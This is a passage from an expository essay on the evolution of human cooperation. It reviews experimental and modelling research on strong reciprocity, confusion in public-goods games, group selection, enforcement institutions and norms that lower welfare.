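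### The conclusions of Fehr, Gintis and Bowles

In *Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms* (2002), Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that many people tend to cooperate when others treat them fairly, and to punish those who don't cooperate, in situations where purely self-interested people would do neither. They think cultural selection between groups could explain this tendency as an adaptation, unlike kin selection, direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity or costly signalling, the theory that generous acts advertise a person's hidden strengths to possible mates or allies.

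In *The Evolution of Human Cooperation*, a summary of his book with the economist Samuel Bowles, Gintis (2012) argues that people cooperate partly for selfish reasons, but also because they care about others, want to uphold norms and value ethical conduct for its own sake. He holds that these feelings spread because groups whose members had them survived and expanded at the expense of other groups, a process that needs a separate explanation.

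One can accept Gintis's claims about motives and still doubt his account of how they evolved. Inferring motives from the experiments also needs care, because Fehr and Fischbacher define altruism as a costly act that benefits someone else, whatever the actor wants. An act that counts as altruistic in their experiments might still come from a wish for a warm glow.

Not everybody cooperates when it does not pay them. *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* (Fehr and Henrich, 2003) describes games in which one player can send money to another, who then decides whether to send any back. Typically, between 40 and 60 per cent of the second players return more when they have received more. Often another 40 to 60 per cent return nothing, however much the first player sent.

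### Generous or confused?

In the public-goods game without punishment, a player makes the most money by giving nothing. Contributions can't go below zero, so players who misunderstand the rules can only err by giving too much, which looks like generosity. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West, biologists at Oxford, have argued for more than a decade that much of the giving comes from such mistakes.

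Players typically start by giving about half their tokens and give less in each round, but researchers dispute why. Fehr and Fischbacher explain the fall by conditional cooperation, meaning that many people give if others do, but a little less. If players expect the others to give 80 per cent, they might give 50 on average. They then expect 50 and give 30, and so on. Fehr and Henrich cite an experiment in which about half the players gave more when others did, while some 30 per cent gave nothing regardless of what others gave. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, traced the decline to people's wish to give somewhat less than others. Burton-Chellew and West think instead that players misunderstand the game at first and gradually learn that keeping tokens earns more.

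One way to tell these explanations apart is to remove the other people. Burton-Chellew and West had players put money into a "black box" that returned an amount fixed by a formula, with no mention of a group. According to a Live Science report on the study of 236 people, they put in about as much as players of the ordinary game. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West told players that their partners were computers. The computers gained nothing, so generosity towards them could not explain giving, yet players divided into the same types as in the ordinary game, and about half matched the computers' gifts. Players who misunderstood how to earn the most gave more, and the usual quiz beforehand did not ensure that people understood.

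The researchers also reversed the incentives. One of them describes in PsyPost a game in which players got back more than one token for each token they gave, so giving everything was best for both the player and the group. Players still held tokens back, which left themselves and everyone else poorer. Interpreting giving as kindness would mean interpreting this as spite, but the simpler explanation is that people hedge when they are unsure what to do.

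Their theory also predicts that giving will fall faster in games where players' own choices account for more of the variation in their earnings, because players can then more easily distinguish the effects of their own choices from those of other people's. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, found this pattern across 237 published games. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (2022), a study of 616 people, Burton-Chellew and Guérin report that giving fell most when players could see their own earnings, whether or not they could also see what others gave. More than half said afterwards that they had been trying to make as much money as possible.

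Other experiments have tested whether confusion about the game explains the giving. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some players which strategy would earn the most for themselves and which would earn the most for the group. This made no significant difference to what people gave or what they expected others to give, which is evidence against the view that they gave by mistake. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the ordinary game with one in which players had very little information, and found that simple learning could not produce the pattern of giving that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperation.

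In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues required players to answer ten practice questions correctly before starting. The players then gave significantly more to people than to computers. By the team's own test, only 2.5 per cent of players in one experiment and 4 per cent in the other misunderstood the game.

Two replies appeared within months. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that Wang's team had also asked its trained players the Oxford group's question, whether someone who wants to earn the most in a round should take account of what the others give. The right answer is no, because a token in the pot loses its giver 0.6 whatever the others do, but 74 per cent got it wrong. Some players may wrongly believe that their gift can influence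 what others give in the same round. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that Wang's team had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so nobody can tell whether the extra training helped. They added that players still gave a substantial amount to computers. In their *Reply to Strømland et al.*, Wang and colleagues maintained that experimenters should minimise confusion and not use it to explain cooperation.

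Estimates of how many players are confused run from 2.5 to 74 per cent, depending on the question. Wang's team attributes the gifts to computers to social norms, suggesting that people keep their habit of contributing even where it helps nobody. The Oxford group attributes them to error. Either way, gifts to computers are not evidence of concern for others, and the extra that people give to human partners is much better evidence of it. Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, had already used computer partners and attributed about half of all giving to confusion. Raw contributions are therefore not a reliable measure of altruism, but the evidence does not support treating them all as mistakes.

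Confusion is a much weaker explanation of punishment. A responder who turns down 20 out of 100 almost certainly understood that 20 is more than nothing. Players in Fehr and Gächter's game also had a list of what punishment cost, and confusion alone would not lead them to punish mainly the people who gave least.

### A mind built for repeated dealings

Price accepts that players give up money, but he denies that this shows a disposition that evolved despite harming those who had it. Laboratory games look nothing like the settings in which people's ancestors cooperated. If those ancestors lived in small groups, met the same people repeatedly and talked about one another, then feelings that helped them there might now lead people to give money to an anonymous partner without any benefit to themselves. Similarly, a taste for sugar that once led people to ripe fruit now leads them to soft drinks.

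Fehr and Henrich call this the maladaptation account, and argue against it that people can tell lasting groups from one-off ones. With punishment available, players contributed 95 per cent of their tokens in lasting groups but only 60 to 70 per cent in one-off ones. When experimenters made rewarding and punishing five times as expensive, players immediately did less of both, before they could learn by trial and error. Fehr and Henrich also asked 120 people who had just played one-off games whether they had believed the instructions about anonymity and new partners, and 96 per cent said yes. They also note that monkeys and apes in zoos live in larger and stranger groups than any in the wild, yet do not start cooperating by mistake.

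Their clearest evidence comes from an ultimatum game with several responders, in which the proposer loses the money only if all of them refuse. Offers of a fifth of the money were rejected 80 per cent of the time with one responder but 15 per cent with five. Responders who believed that all the others would refuse were as willing to reject as in the two-player game. So they weren't rejecting offers blindly, but gave up money to punish the proposer when they thought the punishment would work.

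These results show that people can tell a stranger from a neighbour, which is compatible with the mismatch explanation. A simulation that Delton and his colleagues published in 2011 shows why. Some agents met a partner once and others repeatedly, and each agent had only imperfect cues about which kind of meeting it was in. Selection still favoured agents that helped when the cues pointed to a single meeting.

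In the running example, helping a passing stranger loses 1 and turning away a lasting partner loses 35. Suppose that 20 of every 100 meetings begin a lasting relationship, and that an agent's cues are right 80 per cent of the time. The agent will judge 68 meetings to be one-off, correctly in 64 cases and wrongly in 4. If it refuses to help in all 68, it saves 64 and loses 140. It does better to help everyone, even though 94 per cent of its one-off judgements are correct.

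An agent like this could respond to cues exactly as Fehr and Henrich's subjects do, helping more when a relationship looks likely to last but never stopping entirely. It would not need any false belief, so asking people whether they trusted the instructions does not test the theory. Fehr and Henrich have a partial answer. Helping should never be worthwhile if it requires a large enough sacrifice, however long the relationship might last, so people should have evolved the ability to stop helping entirely. In many games, a large minority of people do stop entirely.

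The simulation models pairs, so it doesn't explain why onlookers punish wrongs done to other people. In 2016 Krasnow, Delton, Cosmides and Tooby tested whether onlookers take mistreatment of someone else as a sign of how the wrongdoer would treat the onlookers themselves. Onlookers with no other information made this inference, and it predicted how much they punished. When they learned how the wrongdoer would actually treat them, their punishment depended on that instead. This looks more like self-defence than public spirit, though as far as anyone knows the onlookers weren't consciously trying to protect themselves.

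Among the fifteen societies, those that traded more in markets made higher offers on average, which is hard to explain with the simplest version of the mismatch theory. People who trade more in markets deal with more strangers, so under that theory they should have had more practice at keeping their money when they can expect nothing in return. Local norms about fair dealing explain the higher offers more easily than a misfire shared by all people does, but the two explanations are compatible, since norms could build on feelings that evolved for repeated dealings.

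The mismatch theory is about fitness rather than motives. If it is right, it weakens the case that a special kind of selection produced strong reciprocity, but it does not affect the evidence against purely selfish motives.

### Punishment outside the laboratory

The philosopher Francesco Guala raised a different doubt in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012). He was willing to accept that the games measure a real psychological disposition, but he questioned whether everyday cooperation depends on people who punish others at a loss to themselves. He found no good evidence in the anthropological literature that it does in small egalitarian societies. These societies rely on gossip, ridicule and avoiding offenders, which place very little burden on the punisher. When they punish more harshly, the group usually acts together, so no individual bears much of the burden or risk. Larger societies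 set up institutions to coordinate punishment.

Self-interest could also explain Fehr and Gächter's own examples of punishment. During the British miners' strike of 1984, strikers boycotted shops, expelled strike-breakers from football teams and bands, and made them sing on their own at chapel. This punishment was severe, but the people who imposed it were neighbours who expected to go on living together, and each of them gave up very little. In the American petrol queues of 1979, drivers fought people who pushed in. Those drivers were strangers and the fights were risky, but a driver who fights off a queue-jumper is also defending his own place.

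One reply to Guala is that costly punishment may be rare because the threat of it works. As Fehr and Fischbacher note, punishers lose nothing once everyone cooperates. But punishment would also be rare if nobody were willing to do it. One can find out by breaking a rule on purpose and watching what happens. Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis did this in 2012 at the main underground station in Athens, where the crowds made it unlikely that anyone would meet the offender again. Some passengers confronted the rule-breakers, but most did nothing.

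Laboratory experiments may exaggerate people's readiness to punish, because participants can do it by pressing a button, at a known price and with no risk of retaliation, unlike a passenger who tells off a stranger. Guala's argument is therefore compatible with people being disposed to punish, but it makes it less likely that cooperation in large societies depends on individuals doing so unaided.

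### What self-interest explains and what it leaves over

Self-interest explains much of what people do in these games. It explains why some players never give anything and why free riders start giving when others can punish them. It also explains much of the generosity people show when others are watching. Fehr and Fischbacher describe an experiment in which only half the players could build a reputation. Those players helped others 74 per cent of the time, and the rest did so 37 per cent of the time. In another experiment, responders in the ultimatum game would accept about 3 units out of 10 when nobody would learn of their choice, but demanded more than 4 when future proposers could see their record. More than four-fifths of them raised their demands.

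Self-interest in its ordinary sense less easily explains the 37 per cent who helped without any prospect of a reputation, the responders who still refused 2 units out of 10, and the onlookers who paid to punish on someone else's behalf. An egoist can propose a hidden reward, such as the pleasure of revenge, but Butler's reply that the pleasure depends on a prior desire applies here too.

Researchers still dispute how much ordinary giving in public-goods games comes from concern for others. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024), people decided once how much to give, and the experimenters varied how much each gift was worth to the group. Someone who cares how well the others do should give more when a gift does more good, but people gave about the same whatever it was worth. Excluding the 2.8 per cent who said they had not fully understood the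 task did not change the result. People may have been following a rule of thumb about giving a decent share, which is neither selfish nor altruistic. Or more of them may have been confused than said so, since players who misunderstand the game may well not know it.

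## How large groups keep up cooperation

Kinship, reciprocity and reputation work best among a few people who know one another. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that in models of repeated group cooperation, selection rarely favours cooperating in groups of more than about ten unless the members are very closely related. Yet villages of several hundred people look after shared forests, and states collect taxes from millions. Many researchers think the threat of punishment keeps such groups cooperating. But punishing takes time and money and can provoke revenge, so researchers also need to explain why people are willing to punish.

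### Who bears the cost of punishing?

In the earlier example from Fehr and Gächter's game, three players each spent 2 tokens to punish a free rider who had 44, and ended with 22 each. Suppose one of them, Mary, leaves the punishing to the other two. She ends with 24 tokens and the free rider with 26.4. He would have had 32 if he had given everything, so free riding still leaves him worse off, though Mary spent nothing to punish him. If the other two reason as she did, nobody punishes and the free rider keeps his 44.

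Mary is a second-order free rider, someone who leaves others to pay for enforcing a rule. The other two could punish her too, but that would also cost tokens, and each would again prefer the other to do it.

It is also hard to see how punishment got started. Lehmann, Rousset and colleagues (2007), in *Strong Reciprocity or Strong Ferocity?*, discuss a simple model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in which people meet at random, help or refuse to help, and may then punish those who refused. Let *p* be the share of people who both help and punish, while everyone else does neither. Helping costs *h*, punishing costs *k*, and being punished costs *d*. The punishers do better than the rest when

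*pd* > *h* + (1 − *p*)*k*.

Helping and punishing is advantageous only if the punishment a helper avoids is greater than the cost of helping plus the cost of punishing everyone who doesn't help. If helping costs 1, punishing costs 1 and being punished costs 3, the share of punishers, *p*, must be more than one-half. A few punishers among free riders would therefore die out long before they reached that share.

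Reputation offers a partial solution. Refusing to help a known cheat punishes the cheat while saving the punisher money, and under a rule such as stern judging it also earns the punisher a good reputation. Sasaki and Uchida (2025), in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, add costly fines to such a system. Under their rule, people who help cheats when they should have fined them get a bad reputation and become targets for fines themselves, so second-order free riding is no longer profitable. This works only while some cheats remain, because without cheats nobody can tell who would punish and who would not. If help costs the giver 1 and brings the recipient 5, their equations without fines give a stable mixture of 75 per cent reciprocators and 25 per cent cheats. Effective fines raise the reciprocators' share, but reciprocators must then pass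 a threshold before they can spread. Sasaki and Uchida also assume that everyone agrees about reputations and that nobody makes mistakes, the assumptions most likely to fail in a large population.

### Competition between groups

Other researchers accept that punishers lose out to second-order free riders inside their own group, but argue that groups with punishers do better than groups without them. In cultural group selection, norms spread because the groups that hold them defeat or absorb other groups, or because other groups copy them. Richerson (2003) and his colleagues argue that culture can evolve this way because, like genes, it varies and passes from person to person. By their definition, any inherited difference between units larger than the individual can lead to group selection.

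Cultural groups can compete without killing anyone. *Model 11*, an online tutorial on simulating cultural group selection, gives the example of societies that attract migrants because they have better welfare systems. A defeated group may also disband and its members join the winners.

The usual objection to explaining cooperation by competition between groups is that groups soon become alike, because people move between them and copy whoever is doing best, including free riders. Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson replied in 2003 that punishing differs from contributing. However rare free riders are, a contributor always earns less than a free rider in the same group, by the full cost of contributing. A punisher earns less than a contributor who doesn't punish only when there are free riders to punish. If one person in a hundred is a free rider, punishers lose very little, and modest competition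 between groups can make up for that loss. In their simulations, people tended to copy those who earned more, mostly within their own group. Sometimes two groups fought, the one with more contributors usually won, and copies of its members replaced the losers.

Henrich and Boyd relied on a different kind of copying, in which people tend to do what most of their neighbours do. Once punishment is common, even a slight tendency of this kind can outweigh the small loss from punishing. They extended the argument to punishing people who fail to punish, and so on. Each further stage is needed less often, so the loss becomes smaller. But the same tendency would also keep a group of free riders free riding, so competition between groups would have to favour those that had settled on cooperation.

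Bowles and Gintis (2003), in *The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, did without wars altogether. They simulated twenty groups of twenty people, meant to resemble the foraging bands of the late Ice Age. A member who works produces 0.2 units of fitness for the group to share and loses 0.1. The population has three types:

- Reciprocators work, and pay 0.1 to expel a shirker they catch.
- Cooperators work but never punish, which makes them second-order free riders.
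- Selfish members work only as much as the risk of expulsion makes worthwhile.

Expelled people live alone, at a loss, until another group admits them. Each period a group admits newcomers equal to 3 per cent of its size, or about 12 per cent per generation. Children take after their parents, with a mutation rate of 1 per cent. A group that falls below six members disbands, and people from the largest groups take its place.

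Every simulation began with only selfish people. In the long run, 37 per cent were reciprocators, 25 per cent cooperators and 38 per cent selfish, and people shirked only 11 per cent of the time. The history of one group shows why all three types survived. It began with roughly equal numbers of each, and the reciprocators soon drove out the selfish. Cooperators then multiplied, because they benefited from order without having to punish shirkers. After about twenty periods few reciprocators were left, shirking became safe, and the selfish took over. The group shrank and disbanded seventy periods after it formed. Cooperators, as second-order free riders, thus tended to ruin the groups they took over, while reciprocators survived in others.

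This explains cooperation in bands better than in cities, since reciprocators rarely established themselves in groups of more than about 120. Kinship also helped sustain cooperation. Members of a group had a relatedness of about 10 per cent, and when Bowles and Gintis assigned all the children to groups at random, shirking rose to 24 per cent and the share of reciprocators fell to 22 per cent.

Lehmann and his colleagues suspect that kinship and self-interest played a larger part than Bowles and Gintis allowed. Expelling or weakening a neighbour leaves more room for the punisher's own children, which makes the punishment selfish in the biological sense. In the mathematical model that Lehmann's group built, helping and punishing could spread from very low numbers only if people always inherited the two traits together and neighbours were more likely than strangers to have got them from the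 same ancestor or teacher. If people could inherit one trait without the other, punishment was likely to spread among free riders only when it benefited the punisher directly. Bowles and Gintis's simulations therefore show that strong reciprocity could have evolved in small bands, but not that punishers lost by it overall.

### Combining group competition with repeated dealings

In *Super-additive cooperation* (2024), Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues asked whether competition between groups promotes cooperation better when combined with repeated dealings between the same people. In their model, two players take turns giving each other part of what they have, and the recipient gets double what was given. Many pairs come to cooperate through what the team calls escalation, in which players answer each gift with a slightly larger one until both give everything they have. If each has 10 units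 to give, each then gives up 10 and receives 20 in every round.

Once everybody gives 10, it no longer matters how a player would respond to a smaller gift, so very forgiving players, who are easy to exploit, can become common by chance. A player who answers 10 with 6, facing a partner who answers 6 with 10, receives 20 and gives up only 6. Efferson's team uses the term ambiguous reciprocity for strategies that answer small gifts with larger ones and large gifts with smaller ones. Ambiguous players spread, stingier players displace them, and cooperation collapses. Cooperation never lasted once the simulations allowed such strategies, even when pairs met a hundred or a thousand times. Reciprocity did much better in Nowak's simulations of large populations, so the result depends on which strategies players can try and on the size of the population.

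Competition between groups was almost as unreliable by itself. Groups with more resources were more likely to win contests, but cooperation evolved only if 8 rather than 16 of every 24 members moved to another group in each generation, if even small differences in resources decided contests, and if people moved before they cooperated, so that the gains stayed in the group until it competed.

Repeated dealings and competition between groups together supported cooperation under a far wider range of conditions than either did alone, often even when 16 of 24 people moved between groups. Differences between groups made up only 4 to 7 per cent of the total variation in strategies. In a University of Zurich summary, Efferson explains that repeated dealings make cooperation worthwhile but fragile, and that competition between groups stabilises it. The evolved players were generous towards their own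 group and stingy towards outsiders.

The team found the same pattern in a one-off version of the game played by the Ngenika and Perepka people of Papua New Guinea. Players who moved first gave more to members of their own group than to outsiders. Players who moved second gave back more than they received from their own group and less than they received from outsiders. This fits the combined model better than either process alone, although local norms about the treatment of outsiders, whatever their origin, might produce the same behaviour.

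### Changing the rules

A group can also change the rules its members act under. *Cooperation in large-scale human societies*, a 2021 review by Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann, describes people as playing two games at once. In the economic game they trade, share or contribute, and in the political game they bargain over the rules of the economic one. If they agree on rules that make it in each person's interest to contribute, self-interested people will do so, however large the group. The review calls this the institutional path.

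Medieval merchants traded with strangers from other cities without a common state to enforce contracts. Private courts, known as the Law Merchant, kept records of who had cheated. In a model that the economists Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast published in 1990, merchants pay to check a partner's record because only those who have checked can bring a complaint later. Cheats therefore lose future customers, even though the court cannot force them to pay. Modern credit agencies work on a similar principle.

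Powers and his colleagues think that small and large societies face the same kinds of problem, and that larger ones need more rules to deal with them. The Kapauku of New Guinea had about 120 rules, while about 40,000 new laws took effect in the United States in 2014 alone. But people in small societies also change their rules on purpose. When the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, took up farming, they argued in local meetings and voted to turn public fields into private ones.

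The two accounts also differ over how people copy one another. In some versions of cultural group selection, people follow the majority or imitate prestigious individuals even when the behaviour leaves them worse off. The institutional path requires only that people repeat what benefits them. The review favours the second view because adults in several experiments declined to conform when it would lose them money. It also notes that formal models have generally failed to show that copying the majority favours cooperation, although the results for copying prestigious people are better. Powers and his colleagues admit that people probably mix these ways of deciding.

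The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected the best-known evidence that people can make such rules for themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she studied fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that users had managed together, some for centuries. The lasting ones tended to have clear boundaries, a say for users in changing the rules, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and rose with repeated offences. Good rules could make monitoring take almost no extra effort. Where farmers in Spain took water in turn, they monitored each other just by looking after their own water. The next farmer in line waited nearby and could see if the present one took too long, and the present one could see if the next started early.

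Rules that people make for their own advantage may serve only the people who make them. In *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules* (2017), Manvir Singh, Richard Wrangham and Luke Glowacki argue that rules reflect how well competing parties can enforce what they want. If neighbours are about equally strong, each wants the others to stop stealing from him, and they may end up with a ban on theft that helps them all. If a few are much stronger, the rules will suit those few. Singh and his colleagues add that this process can speed up or hold back cultural group selection. Powers and his colleagues similarly cite ancient Egypt, where despotic rulers bent the rules in their own favour.

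Businesses can also run the institutions that sustain cooperation, and they may profit from tolerating some dishonesty. In *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025) model an online marketplace that labels sellers as trustworthy or not and earns a commission on each sale. Suppose it labels 90 per cent of honest sellers trustworthy. With the figures from one of their examples, dishonest sellers make up about 8 per cent of the market if the platform never labels them trustworthy, and 12 per cent if it mislabels 40 per cent of them. Buyers are worse off in the second case, but the platform earns more. If it mislabelled more than about 42 per cent of dishonest sellers, buyers would no longer trust its ratings and trade would end.

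### An easy duty that supports a hard one

An institutional explanation of cooperation must also explain who maintains the institution. Monitors can take bribes, and other members can skip meetings and avoid paying fees, so second-order free riding returns in another form. In *The social leverage effect* (2024), Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues propose that reputation can solve this problem even where it is too weak to solve the original cooperation problem.

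One example is the forests that Japanese villages owned in common. A villager gained a lot by cutting too much, and his neighbours were unlikely to see him do it, so fear of a bad reputation was not enough to stop him. Villages therefore hired monitors, known as detectives, to find and fine offenders. A detective could also cheat, by soliciting bribes or imposing unfair fines, but people were likely to notice, and he would lose a reputation he had worked for. It was therefore easier for a detective to stay honest than for a villager to limit his cutting, and honest detectives gave villagers a reason to cut less.

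In the model, long-lived "actors" meet short-lived "choosers". A chooser may trust an actor, which gives the actor 2 units. The actor can then keep faith, which gives the chooser 1 unit, or cheat. Half the time an actor plays this game, and the other half the actor decides whether to contribute to an institution that rewards other people for keeping faith or punishes them for cheating. Contributors gain nothing but a better reputation. Keeping faith is visible to later choosers a quarter of the time, and contributing three-quarters of the time. Contributing also costs a third as much as keeping faith.

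Suppose keeping faith lowers an actor's payoff by 0.5. Without an institution, an actor who keeps faith has a 0.25 chance of being seen and then a 0.5 chance of playing the trust game in the next round, where being trusted adds 2. The expected gain is at most 0.25, so even a perfectly patient actor would cheat. Contributing to an institution lowers the payoff by only about 0.17 and brings an expected gain of 0.75, so even fairly impatient actors will contribute.

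The outcome then depends on the institution's efficiency, which is the amount of incentive it produces from each unit it receives. Lie-Panis and his colleagues compare efficiencies of 1/3 and 3, with half the incentives going to fines and half to monitoring. If four-fifths of actors contribute, their equations give the following results when keeping faith costs 0.5:

| | Chance that behaviour is seen | Fine for cheating | Who keeps faith |
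|---|---|---|---|
| No institution | 25% | 0 | nobody |
| Efficiency 1/3 | 29% | 0.02 | nobody |
| Efficiency 3 | 65% | 0.20 | at best, those who value the next round at least about half as much as the present one |

Whether someone contributes must also help choosers predict whether that person will keep faith. In this example a chooser gives up 0.5 by trusting someone and gets back 1 if the actor keeps faith, so choosers will trust a known contributor only if more than half of contributors keep faith. That can happen because contributing and keeping faith both require patience. With the efficient institution, some cooperation survived in patient populations even when actors gave up more than 0.75 by keeping faith, three times the level at which reputation alone fails. In populations that were already cooperating easily, the institution made people slightly worse off, by up to 1 per cent,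 because they were contributing to monitoring they didn't need.

The result follows largely from the assumption that maintaining the institution takes less sacrifice and is easier to observe than the behaviour it enforces. That is plausible for a village detective, but less so for an official who takes bribes in private. Lie-Panis and his colleagues also leave out people who use the institution's powers for their own ends, and suggest this as a subject for later work. In support of their account, they cite evidence that the Tsimane of the Amazon more often name a man as a cooperation partner if he settles many disputes, and that people across 23 societies are more honest in private where institutions work better. But good institutions may teach honesty, so the second finding doesn't show which came first.

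### A forest and a tax office

Powers and his colleagues suggest testing the rival explanations by finding out whether the people who monitor and punish gain or lose by it. If they lose, groups need people willing to enforce rules even when they lose by it, and the models of competing groups explain how such people could exist. If they gain, changed rules are probably enough to keep up cooperation.

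The detectives in the Japanese forests seem to have gained from their work, and if so, they did not need to be strong reciprocators. Ostrom writes that people who catch others breaking the rules of a commons win status and prestige. She also reports, from Margaret McKean's research on Japanese villages, that a detective could properly demand cash and saké from offenders and use them for his own entertainment. In a 2019 draft of their review, Powers and colleagues describe letting monitors keep part of the fines as a common solution.

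In a Danish tax experiment published by Henrik Kleven and colleagues in 2011, officials audited a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Evasion was close to zero on income that employers or banks had reported to the tax office, and substantial on income that only the taxpayer had reported. If people paid mainly because they had absorbed a norm of paying, evasion should have depended much less on who reported the income.

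The officials must also be honest. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024) models a tax that funds an institution whose only job is to publish everyone's reputation. Evaders it catches get a bad reputation, and others lose nothing by refusing to help them. Otherwise cooperative people will pay as long as the chance of being caught in each round is greater than the tax as a share of the institution's value. If the tax takes a quarter of that value, the institution must catch more than a quarter of evaders in every round. That is hard to achieve with audits alone, which helps to explain why tax offices rely on employers' reports.

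Officials who take bribes risk losing their salaries, so poorly paid officials are cheaper to bribe. Suppose 1,000 people pay a tax to fund a single official who misjudges 2 per cent of cases, and each act of help takes 1 unit from the helper and gives the recipient 5. Under Kessinger and Plotkin's formula, stopping cheats from buying good reputations requires auditing the official about once every 270 rounds if the tax takes a tenth of the institution's value, but about once every 35 rounds if it takes a hundredth.

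Evidence that enforcers gain counts against the theory that they act at a loss, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of group competition. A village may have set up paid detectives out of self-interest, and its rules may then have spread because neighbours copied them or because villages without such rules declined. Powers and his colleagues accept that group competition could spread rules that already benefit the people who follow them. To find out whether this happened, historians would have to trace where particular rules came from and how quickly they spread. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated in 1995, from records of group extinctions in New Guinea, that a practice would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread by groups replacing one another. Rules that changed within a generation, as among the Ache, must have spread by bargaining or copying.

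It would also help to know whose interests the rules serve. If Singh and his colleagues are right, a village's rules should change when the balance of power within it changes, even if the new rules weaken the village. If competition between groups is the stronger force, rules that weaken a village should be rare wherever villages compete hard, and neighbouring villages with similar forests might have different rules for reasons largely unrelated to who holds power in each.

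The most direct test would be to remove the monitors' rewards. If the institutional path fully explained monitoring, detectives would stop patrolling when they received no saké or credit and nobody could see them. Some onlookers paid to punish in Fehr and Fischbacher's anonymous game, which suggests that some detectives would carry on. But most passengers in Athens let rule-breakers pass, which suggests that there might be too few such detectives to guard a forest.

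## Norms that raise welfare and norms that lower it

Japanese villagers paid detectives to enforce limits on cutting the forest, and the limits probably left the villagers better off even after that expense. The detectives could have enforced a pointless rule just as well, such as one fining anyone who visited the shrine bareheaded. So explaining how a group maintains a norm doesn't show that the norm benefits the group.

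### Why a bad norm can last

A norm is stable if nobody gains by being the only one to break it. The test is to compare what a person gets by obeying with what they would get by disobeying while everyone else obeys. How people would fare without the norm doesn't affect whether it is stable.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1992 paper "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups" shows that punishment can sustain a norm whether or not it benefits the group. Suppose ten people hold a norm that each must spend 2 units a day on a ritual that benefits nobody. Anyone who skips it is fined 1 unit by each of the others, and imposing a fine costs half a unit. Skipping saves 2 units but incurs 9 in fines, so everyone performs the ritual. A member could save half a unit by not fining a skipper, but would lose far more because the norm also tells people to fine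 those who fail to fine. Since nobody skips, nobody has to impose a fine. All ten are 2 units a day poorer than they would be without the norm, yet skipping becomes worthwhile for any one of them only once eight of the other nine have stopped fining. The fines would sustain the ritual in the same way if it made the crops grow.

According to *Tit for Tattling* (2022), this requires people to punish those who break the rule, those who fail to punish the rule-breakers, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd explain that in the 1992 result, when nobody punishes the non-punishers, punishing can spread only if punishers gain more from it than they lose, and even then it stays fairly uncommon because of second-order free riders.

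A harmful norm may persist even without fines. In the model in *The Puzzle of Prosociality* (Gintis 2001), people acquire norms through their upbringing and by noticing which ones bring higher payoffs, and norms that lower payoffs for both the individual and the group can be stable. Groups with such norms should eventually lose out to others, but that can take centuries. The fact that a custom is old and widely obeyed is therefore weak evidence that it helps those who obey it.

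### When enforcement uses up the gains

A norm with a useful aim can leave people worse off if enforcing it uses too many resources. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, measure welfare as the sum of everyone's payoffs minus the resources used to change people's behaviour. In their game, a cooperator gives up 1 and the partner gains 2. A punisher cooperates, then gives up another 1 to reduce a cheating partner's payoff. If the reduction is 3, the payoffs are as follows.

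| Who meets | First player gets | Second player gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cooperator and cheat | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two cheats | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Punisher and cheat | −2 | −1 | −3 |

The punisher and the cheat end up 3 units poorer between them, while two cheats would have broken even. The fine does give the cheat a reason to reform, since he would have gained 1 by cooperating with the punisher. But it removes 4 units in all, and each act of cooperation adds only 1. The group therefore recovers the loss only after the cheat has cooperated in four later meetings where he would otherwise have cheated.

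In the full model, fifty people meet one another and choose whether to always cooperate, always cheat, or punish cheats. They tend to copy those who do better, and occasionally choose at random. A second version replaces the punishers with rewarders, who cooperate and then give up 1 unit of their own payoff to raise a cooperating partner's. Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward did, but reward usually produced more welfare. Making each fine larger, while the punisher gave up the same amount, tended to lower welfare even though more people cooperated.

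Part of the advantage of reward comes from the assumption that a reward is worth three times what the giver spends on it. If each of two rewarders spends 1 unit to give the other 3, they end with 3 each, and 4 of their 6 units come from the rewards rather than from cooperation. A friend's thanks might be worth three times the effort of giving it, but a cash reward is worth only what the giver spends, so it leaves the total unchanged. The finding about harsh fines doesn't depend on this assumption. Some of the other results reflect the set-up more than the incentives. For example, when people copied one another almost at random, about two-thirds cooperated even if the incentive had no effect, because two of the three available strategies involve cooperating.

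Han and colleagues also modelled an outside institution that hands out the rewards or fines. Equally efficient rewards and fines produced the same amount of cooperation, but rewards left welfare positive under a much wider range of conditions. Fines left welfare positive only if the institution could take more than 2 units from a cheat for every unit it spent. If it could take 3, the fine that maximised welfare was about 1.6, and about 80 per cent of people cooperated. Heavier fines would have increased cooperation further but lowered welfare.

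In this model, nobody receives the money from a fine. A tax office keeps the fines it collects, so the example overstates society's loss from them, though it fits prison sentences and feuds better. The model also leaves out how people in lasting groups learn one another's habits. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton reported in 2008 that punishment made groups poorer over ten rounds of a public-goods game but richer over fifty, because players soon contributed nearly everything and seldom had to punish. Punishment can therefore leave a group better off if the group lasts and cheats learn to contribute.

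### Punishing generosity and enforcing waste

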